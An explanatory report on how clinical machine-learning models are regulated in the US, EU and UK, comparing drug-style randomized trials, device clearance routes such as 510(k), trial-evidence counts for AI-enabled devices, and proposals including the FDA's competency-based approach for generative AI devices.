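# Regulating clinical machine-learning models with the tools used for drugs: randomized trials, adverse-event reporting and recalls

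## How drugs, medical devices and clinical models are regulated today

A clinical model is a machine-learning model whose output informs or makes a decision about a patient's care. Hospitals use such models to read scans and to predict which patients are about to deteriorate, and patients use them at home to ask about symptoms. For decades, drug makers have followed a fixed process in which they test a drug in stages, compare it with existing treatment, watch for harm once it is on sale and withdraw it if it proves unsafe. Most clinical models go through a different process, under laws written for medical devices such as catheters and scanners, and some fall outside device law altogether.

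The term covers very different products. An image reader marks possible tumours on a mammogram or CT scan for a radiologist to check. A sepsis alert runs inside a hospital's records system and uses vital signs and laboratory results to estimate the risk that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It notifies a nurse or doctor when the estimate crosses a threshold. A chatbot advises patients who describe their symptoms, without a clinician's involvement. *Health Care Artificial Intelligence* (McNair and Price, 2019), a chapter on US law for the National Academy of Medicine, defines clinical AI in almost the same way and distinguishes it from software that schedules appointments or helps doctors with paperwork.

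### How a drug reaches patients

Researchers first test a drug in cells and animals to learn what it does and at what dose it becomes toxic. If the results are good enough, the maker asks the regulator (in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration, or FDA) for permission to test it in people. Phase 1 trials usually enroll a few dozen volunteers, most of them healthy, to look for safe doses and side effects. Phase 2 trials enroll up to several hundred patients with the disease and give a first indication of whether the drug works. Phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or the treatment already in use, in several hundred to several thousand patients.

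Phase 3 is normally a randomized trial, which assigns patients, clinicians or whole sites by chance to one treatment or the other. Without chance assignment, doctors tend to give a new treatment to patients who differ from the rest, for example by being younger or sicker, and researchers cannot separate the treatment's effect from the effect of that difference. In a randomized trial of a clinical model, the comparison group would get standard care, the care patients would receive without the model.

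Trials also differ in what they measure. A patient outcome is a result that matters directly to the patient, such as death, disability or readmission to hospital. A surrogate endpoint is a measure that stands in for a patient outcome, such as blood pressure in a drug trial or the number of lesions detected in a trial of an image reader. The FDA accepts surrogate endpoints for many drugs. Doctors trust blood pressure as a surrogate because lowering it prevented strokes in many trials. The number of lesions detected is less directly tied to patient outcomes, because detecting a lesion helps the patient only if the lesion would have done harm, someone acts on the finding and the treatment works.

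After phase 3, the maker files a New Drug Application. US law requires "substantial evidence" that the drug works, which typically means large phase 3 trials with a main endpoint fixed in advance, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026). Even these trials are too small to catch rare harms, so makers must keep recording and reporting them once the drug is on sale. Makers later withdraw some drugs, as Merck did in 2004 with the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) after a trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it than among those on placebo.

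### The US routes for devices

Congress set up the present US system for regulating medical devices in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. The law sorts devices into three classes by the risk to patients if the device fails. Class III, the highest, includes devices that sustain life and devices that may present an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) traces the decision to include software to a draft FDA policy of 1987, which applied a word for physical objects to stand-alone programs. Vincent Brannigan, an academic who had testified to a congressional committee the year before, complained that FDA staff saw medical software as "some kind of new bedpan".

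Apart from simple products that need no review, a new device reaches the US market by one of three routes.

Class III devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must provide clinical evidence that gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The amount of evidence required varies, and McNair and Price note that the FDA has long been flexible even for this class, taking into account the device, its conditions of use and its warnings.

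De Novo classification is for low- or moderate-risk devices with nothing comparable on the market. The maker has to show that the device itself is safe and effective. Once the FDA grants the request, later makers can cite that device as a precedent.

510(k) clearance, named after a section of the statute, allows a company to sell a device because it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. The two must share an intended use (the purpose, patients, users and setting that the maker names for the product), and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. The FDA often asks for performance data, which for software that reads medical images commonly means results from running it on stored scans with known diagnoses.

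| Route | Products | What the maker must show | Randomized trial before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Drug Application | New drugs | Safety, and substantial evidence of effectiveness | Usual |
| Premarket approval | Class III devices | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, with clinical evidence | Sometimes |
| De Novo | New kinds of low- or moderate-risk device | Safety and effectiveness of the device itself | Uncommon |
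| 510(k) | Devices similar to one on the market | Substantial equivalence to the predicate | Rare; some makers submit no clinical study |

According to Kim, 96 percent of AI-enabled devices (clinical models, or products containing one, that the law treats as medical devices) came through 510(k). In 2019 McNair and Price had expected that clinical models that counted as devices would generally need De Novo classification or premarket approval instead. The yearly number of AI-enabled devices rose from 18 in 2016 to 235 in 2024, while the total for devices of all kinds hardly changed. In *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Mesko (2026) counted about 1,600 AI-enabled devices in all by September 2026. Since a predicate may itself have come through 510(k), a model can be cleared on the basis of a chain of earlier products, none of which went through a clinical trial.

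Devices face lighter legal requirements than drugs. One reason, McNair and Price explain, is that engineers usually understand how a device works and how it breaks, and can settle much of its design through bench testing, while a drug's effects in the body are harder to foresee. They add that this argument about design does not in general hold for clinical models, because training a model is itself a kind of observational study, and its makers may learn how to improve it only after clinicians have begun to use it. Kim goes further, calling substantial equivalence incompatible with machine learning and describing 510(k) as a route built to avoid safety and efficacy testing. That description is overstated, since 510(k) does require some testing, as Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge. The weakness is that these tests can establish that a model reads stored scans about as well as its predicate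 without anyone having checked what happens to patients when doctors use it.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, makers of all but the lowest-risk devices apply to a notified body, an independent organization that a member state has designated to check products, rather than to a government agency like the FDA. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment falls above the lowest class, so its maker cannot certify it alone. The maker must file a clinical evaluation, which for software can often rest on accuracy studies with stored data. A product that passes carries the CE mark.

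The AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of duties. AI in a device that needs a notified body's review counts as "high-risk", and its maker will have to meet requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The requirements do not include a randomized trial. None of these duties applies to AI-enabled devices yet. In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The duties will now apply to AI embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's summary. This is a one-year delay for medical devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Stand-alone high-risk systems, which may include some medical devices, must comply from 2 December 2027.

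Device makers had hoped for more than a delay, and in March 2026 the European Parliament voted to move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of its duties would have applied to them only through device law (IPN, *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*). The provisional deal of 6 May left out this change. The industry association MedTech Europe complained in its *AI Digital Health Newsletter* that medical technologies stay under both laws. According to Taylor Wessing, the European Commission did gain the power to limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already imposes equivalent ones.

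EU device law may soon loosen. On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform that would relax the risk classes of certain devices, drop the fixed five-year recertification cycle and open faster routes for "breakthrough" products (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*). The European Parliament's public health committee has kept most of the proposal (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026).

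Great Britain has kept its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from EU directives that the EU has since replaced. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces the regulations and accepts many devices that carry the CE mark. In 2025, much stand-alone software was in the lowest risk class, where makers certify their own products, and the agency planned to move such software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

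### Models outside device law

All these routes apply only to products that the law treats as devices. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took a large group of clinical models out of that category. Software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if its maker intends it to meet four conditions together:

1. It does not take in or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
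2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, for example test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on it.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency currently interprets these conditions. The FDA issued this non-binding guidance on 29 January to replace a version of 6 January. Software that analyses medical images fails the first condition, so it is always a device. For other data, the FDA considers how continuous the measurements are. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, and software that uses it can be exempt. The stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern, so software that analyses it is a device.

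The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. A program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can therefore fall outside device rules, but it becomes a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. By this reasoning, a sepsis alert that calls for immediate treatment is also a device. Yet hospitals adopted the best-known sepsis alert, made by the records company Epic, without FDA clearance. More than half of US hospitals had it by the time an outside evaluation, cited by Abulibdeh and colleagues, found that it missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients.

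The 2026 guidance also relaxed an earlier rule. In 2022 the FDA said that software giving a single recommendation instead of a list of options was directing the doctor and so failed the third condition. Critics, including the chair of the Senate's health committee, argued that some of the agency's conditions had no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). The FDA has not changed its reading of the statute, but it will not enforce device rules against such software where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a program that names a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. On 7 January the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according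 to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

The fourth condition is an important part of this scheme, but it fits machine learning poorly. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. This information lets a doctor judge whether the developers tested the model on similar patients, but it does not explain why the model gave a particular patient a particular score. With a large neural network, the maker may not know either. An exempt model needs no clearance, and the device rules on reporting harm and on recalls do not apply to it. The government can bring exempt software back under device law by a formal order if it finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely.

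Regulation is less settled for models that a hospital trains on its own records, runs only on its own patients and does not sell. McNair and Price compare them to tests that a hospital laboratory develops in-house and provides as a service, and suggest that the law on laboratory quality may suit some of these models better than device law. EU law expressly allows a health institution to make and use its own devices without a CE mark, on conditions that include not passing them to another organization.

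A chatbot that a company sells to advise patients on their symptoms is a device under US law. The 2016 exemption covers only advice to health professionals, and the FDA states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the device definition, though it chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. General chatbots are harder to classify because the definition depends on the purpose for which the maker offers the product. The FDA applies the same test to hardware, so an activity monitor that measures the body is not a device if nobody intends or markets it for a medical purpose. A company that offers an assistant for writing, coding and conversation can argue that the assistant is not a device, even if many users ask it about chest pain. The FDA has put a draft guidance on generative AI among its top priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to *FDA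 to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

The Federal Trade Commission can still act against misleading health claims about these products, and injured patients can sue under state law. Both kinds of action usually come after the harm, and neither requires anyone to run a trial.

### The proposal to borrow from drug regulation

Chen, Pierson and colleagues tentatively suggest, in one sentence of their review *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2021, first posted in 2020), that regulators could draw on drug rules for clinical models. A randomized trial would measure a model's benefit to patients against standard clinical practice, and a development pipeline like the one for drugs would set out a procedure for adverse events and for recalling models.

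The review relies on an earlier work for each part. For the trial, it cites "Reporting guidelines for clinical trials evaluating artificial intelligence interventions are needed", a 2019 article by Liu, Rivera and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*. That article covers how researchers should report trials of AI, a narrower question than whether the law should require such trials. For the pipeline, the review cites "We should treat algorithms like prescription drugs", a 2019 essay by Coravos, Chen, Gordhandas and Stern in the magazine *Quartz*. Irene Chen is also an author of the review.

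In their review, Chen and colleagues also discuss the limits of randomized trials. They cite research on the trials behind asthma treatment, whose entry rules would have excluded an estimated 94 percent of adults with asthma. A trial can give a sound answer about patients who differ greatly from those doctors usually treat. Models are especially prone to this problem because their accuracy often drops when they are used on a new hospital's patients. Chen and colleagues also ask regulators to examine the treatment that goes with a model's output, since a prediction affects a patient only when somebody acts on it.

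The proposal is addressed to the FDA as the body responsible for clinical models. If such rules were added only to device law, they would not cover exempt decision-support software, most general chatbots or, perhaps, hospitals' own models.

### How much trial evidence AI-enabled devices have

In August 2026, Abulibdeh and colleagues published the most comprehensive count so far. They looked for trials of all 1,357 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025, more than three quarters of them in radiology. They could link 34 devices (2.5 percent) to a registered prospective trial, one that enrols patients and follows them forward in time. Of those 34 devices, 12 had results posted in the trial registry, 12 had an article in a peer-reviewed journal, and three had a trial whose main endpoint was a patient outcome.

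The paper's table classes four of the 34 studies as retrospective, and 62 percent of the studies were observational, so the number of randomized trials is even smaller. Twenty-eight measured diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate endpoint, and three measured workflow or similar matters. Nine enrolled fewer than 100 people, and companies sponsored 32 of the studies.

The figure of 34 is almost certainly too low because of how the authors searched. They used a program to collect trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages, then searched PubMed, the main index of medical journals, for articles carrying those numbers. This method finds a trial only if the summary gives its registration number, so it misses trials that began after clearance and, as a rule, those that university researchers ran independently. Some summaries were not available in full, and the authors did not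 search registries other than ClinicalTrials.gov. They also ran a separate automated PubMed search that paired product names with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". That search could find some of the missing trials of patient outcomes, but not those whose abstracts leave out the product's name.

The article seems to have left out a trial that appears in its own reference list. The MASAI trial, a randomized trial in Sweden, tested AI support for reading screening mammograms using Transpara, which the FDA has cleared. Yet the table of the 34 trials has none that took place in a single country outside the United States. Unless MASAI was filed under "international" or "unknown", the article's method missed one of the largest randomized trials of a clinical model.

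Other counts also show limited clinical testing. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues examined 521 AI-enabled devices in a study reported by Medical Xpress (2024). They found prospective validation for 148 of them, randomized trials for 22, and no published clinical validation for 226. The share with prospective validation was 28 percent, compared with 2.5 percent in the later and larger count. Much of the gap must come from definitions, since their study did not require a registered trial with a link from an FDA page. Among orthopaedic devices, 8.6 percent reported a formal clinical trial and 22.8 percent reported no clinical testing, according to *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*. The review *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* reports that 3.2 percent of 1,016 devices were backed by high-quality trials. On a broader measure, 505 of 903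 devices had a clinical performance study of any kind at the time of clearance, as reported by Hayes (2025) in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*.

The share of devices with some prospective study is therefore uncertain by a factor of about ten. The finding on patient outcomes is more reliable, because even if the search had missed nine out of every ten trials that measured them, the true number would be about 30, or 2 percent of the devices on the list.

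Abulibdeh and colleagues had no comparison group of other devices, so it is unknown whether AI-enabled devices are worse in this respect. A missing trial does not mean that the maker broke the rules. Chouffani El Fassi told MedTech Dive that many of the devices "legally did not need" validation data because equivalence to a predicate was enough.

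## Whether to treat a model as a drug, a device or a clinician

A legislator who wants better evidence about clinical models must first decide what kind of product a model is. The legal category determines which officials review it, what its maker must show before sale and which duties continue afterwards. Lawmakers could treat models as drugs, keep them under device law but supervise them more closely in use, or examine them somewhat as medical boards examine doctors. Some scholars would have regulators review the staff and working routine around a model as well as the model itself.

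The FDA cannot regulate clinical models as drugs unless Congress changes the law. US law excludes a product from the device category if it achieves its main purpose through chemical action in the body or by being metabolized. Clinical models don't work in either of these ways, so the exclusion doesn't apply to them. In *Genus Medical Technologies v. FDA* (2021), a federal appeals court held that the agency may not regulate a product as a drug if it meets the definition of a device.

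### Kim's case for the drug category

Kim argues that clinical models have more in common with drugs than with catheters, because nobody can work out how either will behave by inspecting its structure. The legal scholar Nicholson Price coined the term "black-box medicine" for products that reach conclusions in ways even their makers cannot follow. Kim traces the problem to nonlinearity. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A linear sepsis score might be:

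score = b₀ + b₁ × temperature + b₂ × heart rate + b₃ × lactate

A reviewer can see from the weight b₂ how much a faster heartbeat raises the score, whatever the other values are. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit combines the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function, so the effect of heart rate depends on all the other inputs, and a reviewer cannot read it from any single weight. Kim would leave linear models under ordinary software review and require empirical testing for nonlinear ones. Sara Gerke, another legal scholar, has suggested drawing the line at interpretability instead. Kim replies that people disagree about what counts as interpretable, and that some methods give doctors only an illusion of understanding.

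Drugs pose a similar difficulty. Chemists can describe a molecule exactly but can't predict all its effects in the body, and doctors used acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades without knowing how it worked. Drug law therefore requires tests in people.

A model's opacity is a good reason to test it, but nonlinearity is a poor criterion for deciding which models need trials. A doctor could read every weight in a linear sepsis score and still not know whether more patients survive when nurses receive its alerts. That depends on how quickly the nurses respond and whether early treatment works. For the same reason, neural networks would still need trials even if we had better tools for interpreting them.

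Kim also argues that learned models do not fit the assumptions behind 510(k) clearance. A manufacturer can prove substantial equivalence by showing that a device has the same technological characteristics as its predicate. Two catheters of the same material, diameter and shape will probably perform alike, but neural networks with the same architecture may not even do the same job. Engineers have used one type of network to recognize speech, read images and classify particle collisions. Identical training data do not guarantee identical models either. In an experiment Kim cites, Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four identical networks from different random starting points. Some learned features appeared in all four, while others had no counterpart in the other networks. In tests on the language model BERT, changing only the random starting values of the final layer before retraining shifted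 accuracy by tens of percentage points.

A maker can also cite a predicate that uses different technology. WRDensity, a program for assessing breast density that the FDA cleared in 2020, traces back through a chain of predicates to products without AI. The risk classes do little to correct for this. Software that analyses snoring is in the same class as software that assesses a stroke in its first six hours. Kim counts 16 of 1,247 AI-enabled devices in Class III, or 1.3 percent, compared with 22 percent of all non-exempt devices that the FDA authorized from 2016 to 2024.

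These objections apply to comparing how two models are built, but a regulator could compare their results instead. Kim proposes a reform of this kind if models remain regulated as devices. A maker could cite a predicate only after showing, on recent data absent from the training set, that the new model performs at least as well as the predicate. The FDA could also refuse clearance over uses the maker has not named. The first change would fix the comparison between models but would not show whether the predicate had ever helped a patient.

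If Congress did move models into the drug category, Kim would not expect them to go through the same phases as drugs or to cost as much to test. Makers could run many candidates on stored data, and only the final evaluation would need clinicians to use the model in practice. Kim concedes several difficulties even so:

- The FDA's drug center would have to hire AI specialists whose knowledge would be of little use in the rest of its work. The device center already deals with many kinds of technology.
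- Nearly every AI product would become a combination product, the legal term for one that joins, for example, a drug and a device. The model would count as the drug and the software around it as the device.
- Each new version of a model would need its own application, which Kim considers arguably right, while routine fixes to the surrounding software would need awkward exemptions.
- Future AI systems may resemble drugs less than current ones do.

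Kim therefore prefers a new FDA center, provisionally called the Center for Medical AI Evaluation and Research. It would curate data sets, develop benchmarks and perhaps publish models it had validated. Kim thinks its main advantage would be flexibility in dealing with products that act more like practitioners. RayStation, which the FDA cleared in 2025, builds a 3D model of a patient's organs from scans, plans how to destroy a tumour with a proton beam and carries out the plan. It is unclear whether a doctor who clicks "execute treatment" takes over responsibility for that plan.

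The FDA lost many staff in 2025, and Kim admits that opening a center is probably not a high priority for the agency. The FDA also has little freedom to create new routes to market. It piloted a faster route for nine software companies that it considered well run, but conceded at the end that it lacked the statutory authority for such a route. A new center would change who reviews models, but Congress would still have to decide whether those reviewers should require a randomized trial.

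### Comparing models and drugs property by property

A drug stays the same after approval, because each tablet contains the molecule that researchers tested and a new molecule is a new drug. According to Kim, all current medical models are locked, meaning that their parameters do not change until the maker releases a new version. Each version is therefore about as stable as a drug, although its performance can drift as patients, data or medical practice change. Devices built on generative AI are less stable. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that makers can change the prompts, the documents that the model retrieves and the filters on its output, and that an outside supplier may update the underlying model.

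A model also differs from a drug in that it works only through its users, whereas a swallowed tablet acts on the body whether or not the doctor understands it. Kim cites studies in which advice from models improved decisions when it was right but worsened them by much more when it was wrong. A trial of a model therefore has to include its users, and the result applies only to users with similar skills and training.

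A model's performance also varies between sites, because its input depends on the local scanners, laboratory methods and record-keeping. Patients respond differently to a drug, but the tablet is the same in every hospital. Yu, Mohajer and Eng reviewed 86 image-reading systems in 2022, and Kim reports that 70 of them did worse on data from outside their development set. About half showed a drop in accuracy of 5 percent or less, and a few lost more than 20 percent. A model's good trial result at one hospital is therefore weaker evidence about other hospitals than a drug's would be.

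A model's nearest equivalent to a dose is the threshold at which it raises an alert. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. At a low threshold, a model might flag 45 of them and 300 other patients, so about one alert in eight would be correct. At a high threshold, it might flag only 30 of them and 60 others, so one alert in three would be correct. A hospital that changes the threshold changes the balance between missed cases and false alarms, much as a doctor who changes a dose trades benefit against side effects. Makers could test several thresholds before a large trial, as drug makers test several doses. Unlike drug doses, however, thresholds have no point at which the model becomes toxic.

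Doctors may use both drugs and devices off-label, meaning for purposes the regulator has not approved. Kim argues that drug trials give patients some protection by establishing which doses are safe, and that models have no such limit. But this protection can be weak. In one of Kim's own examples, a doctor prescribed Adderall, an approved treatment for attention deficit disorder, to about 800 children for weight loss.

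Off-label use is even more tempting with models, since many can do more than their labels mention. Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke alerts doctors to scans that may show a stroke, so that they read those scans first. If the alerts usually prove right, doctors may come to treat them as a diagnosis, a use outside the product's authorization. Generative devices are even less limited in what they can do, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* reports that the FDA accepts they are harder to confine to an intended use.

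New candidate models cost far less to make and test than new candidate drugs. A chemist has to synthesize each new molecule and test it in animals, while a developer can retrain a model as often as the computing budget allows and test every version on the same stored cases. Kim counts this as an advantage, but it also makes it more likely that some version will score well by chance. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions on 200 cases, and each version has a true accuracy of 80 percent. The standard error of each measurement is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. If the versions made their errors independently, the highest of the 20 scores would average about 85 percent, although the version that earned it is no better than the rest. Versions tested on the same cases tend to share errors, which makes the effect smaller. A regulator can avoid the problem by testing the chosen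 version on data that its developer has never seen. The FDA has asked whether outside organizations could keep such data sets, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

Faults can also spread faster through models than through drugs. A contaminated batch of a drug harms only the people who take it, and a harmful molecule reaches patients gradually as doctors adopt the drug. Every copy of a model version has the same faults, and a maker that updates its product over a network can send a bad version to all its hospitals in a day. If several devices depend on the same generative model, a change by its supplier can affect them all at once. The maker can also use the network to undo a change quickly, whereas nobody can take back a swallowed tablet. However, the correction does not help patients whom doctors have already treated on wrong advice.

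The comparison with drugs works best for a locked model with a single narrow use, such as reading mammograms, and worst for a general chatbot, because the chatbot and its uses change too quickly for a trial to evaluate them.

### Device regulation across the product's life

The FDA's established practice is to regulate models under device law and check them throughout the product's life. It calls this the total product life cycle approach, and its 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices includes the general principles. The maker tests a model before sale, then monitors it in use and controls changes to it. If the FDA approves a predetermined change control plan along with the product, the maker may release the updates listed in the plan without a new application.

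This approach suits software, which needs frequent correction. It also reflects a different view of risk. The FDA has said that a patient's inability to get a potentially life-saving treatment is itself a safety concern, and that it may accept more uncertainty about a product if labelling or other measures reduce the risk. Kim considers this a retreat from testing, and quotes a 2015 guidance in which the agency endorsed using controls after a product goes on sale to reduce the data collected beforehand.

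Monitoring can make up for weak testing only if it works well. Kim lists five FDA monitoring programs from recent decades, including MAUDE, the public database of adverse-event reports, and finds that all of them had incomplete data and poor compliance. In a 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the FDA noted a significant gap between the funding it had for a newer system and the funding it expected to need. Testing before sale is uneven too, because the FDA encourages validation without setting a standard for it. In a review by Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), more than half of the validation studies behind AI-enabled devices did not report their sample size.

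Kim nevertheless sees merit in the life-cycle approach if monitoring adds to testing instead of replacing it. Others disagree about how much device law would have to change. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* on the responses to a November 2024 meeting of FDA advisers. The device makers' lobby AdvaMed argued that the agency already had enough power to regulate generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market.

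### Examining a model like a doctor

The newest proposal comes from the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026 that is neither draft nor final guidance. It does not settle what evidence future applications will need or whether the FDA would need new legal powers, and it covers only devices that use generative AI. The FDA did not appear to have authorized any such device by mid-2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. In March, however, it gave breakthrough designation, which brings priority review, to a RecovryAI app for patients.

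Generative devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for anyone to test them all, according to MedTech Dive's report on the paper. Similarly, no examiner can test a medical student on every possible patient, so medical authorities rely on exams, supervised practice, licences and periodic re-evaluation. The FDA is considering a "competency-based" assessment that adapts this system to devices.

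The depth of the assessment would depend on risk, which the FDA describes on two axes. One is how independently the device acts. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels:

1. Non-directive: the device gives information, such as a patient's risk of future heart trouble.
2. Action-directing: it tells somebody what to do, for instance to go to an emergency department.
3. Action-taking with supervision: it acts while a health professional oversees it.
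4. Fully autonomous: it acts without such oversight.

The other axis is how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it. An autonomous function is not always in the highest risk group, because its mistakes may have mild consequences. Lenz compares the scheme to ISO 14971, the international standard for device risk management, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Less human oversight makes it more likely that a wrong output will reach the patient.

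The risk also depends on who uses the model. The FDA is considering whether patients and general practitioners are less able than specialists to notice a mistake. A chatbot may start with general information and become more directive as the conversation goes on. The agency doubts that adding "talk to your doctor" makes the chatbot's advice less directive. Advice on when to seek care can do harm by sending healthy people to hospital or by keeping sick people at home.

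Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not said how positions on the grid relate to device Classes I to III or how much evidence each position would require. The grid also does not determine whether a product is a device.

The first of two parts of the assessment before sale would be benchmarking, which uses reusable tests and data sets to measure performance at a particular time. Wilson Sonsini lists three areas: safety (whether the device avoids dangerous behaviour), clinical proficiency (whether it can do its task) and generalizability (whether its abilities carry over to the range of conditions in which it will be used). Devices that plan and carry out several steps on their own would face additional tests. Makers would have to test the finished device, because its prompts, filters and user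 interface can change how the underlying model performs.

The second part is clinical confirmation under real or realistic conditions. A maker might test the device on past patients' data, with actors who play patients, or in a silent trial, where the device processes live data but staff do not see its output. It might also run a prospective study or ask clinicians to judge the outputs. The FDA stresses that not every device would need a prospective study. It also asks what the device should be compared with. One option is the care patients would probably get without it, which might be a doctor's unaided judgment, a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. This is close to the standard-care comparison in a drug trial. Other comparisons, such as with a panel of clinicians, would measure only whether the answers are good.

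The FDA also says it might accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes to the model. Independent clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs, and automatic checks could look for drift. The FDA has made a similar offer in guidance on other devices, but Lenz says the device center has been reluctant to accept the exchange in practice.

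The exchange would suit errors that clinicians can recognize soon after they happen. It would be much riskier where the harm looks like ordinary illness. If a chatbot tells a patient with early cancer not to worry, the delay may go unnoticed for a year, and a reviewer who sees only the conversation may find nothing wrong with it.

Lenz sees little new in the two-part assessment. Device makers already must verify that a product meets its specification and validate that it meets users' needs, and Lenz regards benchmarking and clinical confirmation as essentially the same activities. Lenz thinks a more basic question is how to write the specification for a device whose output varies, which the FDA has not addressed.

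The comparison with doctors also has limits. Examiners assume that a student who answers a sample of difficult questions can handle easier ones, because knowledge and skill usually go together in people, but a model may pass the difficult questions and fail at something simple. A model can also repeat an error at thousands of sites, while one doctor's errors affect only that doctor's patients. Medical boards do not compare a new doctor's patients with a control group, so a regulator who followed their example closely would have no reason to require a randomized trial.

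The FDA's authority is also uncertain. US states license doctors, and the agency does not regulate the practice of medicine. Some legal experts question its power over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Covington expects formal policy could take months or years. After a 2019 discussion paper on AI-enabled devices, the key guidance documents took several years to appear.

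### Assessing the model, its users and the workflow together

Drug, device and competency rules all call for assessing a product. Gerke, Babic, Evgeniou and Cohen argued in 2020 that regulators should instead assess the whole system, which includes the model, the people who use it and the setting in which they work (*The need for a system view...*, in *npj Digital Medicine*).

Two hospitals might buy the same sepsis-alert model. One sends the alerts to a nurse who has no other duties and can call a doctor at once. The other sends them to an inbox that busy staff check every few hours. The model could be equally accurate at both hospitals but benefit patients only at the first. A regulator who reviewed only the model would reach the same conclusion for both hospitals, and would have to study how staff receive and respond to the alerts to find the difference.

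It is difficult to decide who would carry out such a review. Gerke and colleagues acknowledged that the change would be hard for agencies used to regulating products. A maker cannot control a hospital's staffing, and the FDA could not inspect the workflow of every hospital that buys a model. A more practical version would require trials at several hospitals with different routines, and a label describing the staffing and response times under which the model worked. Each hospital could then compare its own staffing and response times with those in the trials.

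According to Wilson Sonsini, the FDA notes in its discussion paper that for some uses the right thing to evaluate may be the human-AI team. Kim, comparing models to drugs, similarly argues that clinical trials are necessary partly to learn how practitioners actually use a model.

### What companies, clinicians and patients told the FDA

The comment period on the discussion paper ended on 19 October 2026. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, health-care providers and device companies.

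Business groups accepted the idea of two axes but wanted to limit its legal effect. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, suppliers of AI models and health systems, argues that the grid should guide risk management and the amount of evidence, but should not become a new classification system or trigger a particular route to market. The Chamber also asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two makers could otherwise place similar products differently. It warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the categories instead of the risk.

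The U.S. Chamber of Commerce rejects the word "competency" because it suggests general, human-like ability. It wants makers to test each task in the intended use, such as collecting a patient's history or recognizing an emergency, and report where the device fails. This is a sound correction to the comparison with doctors. The Chamber also asks the FDA to give examples of when a silent trial would be enough evidence to support a review. Such a trial can show that a model is accurate on live data, but not whether it helps patients, because nobody acts on the output.

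Health-care provider groups asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Medical Association, the largest association of US doctors, called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

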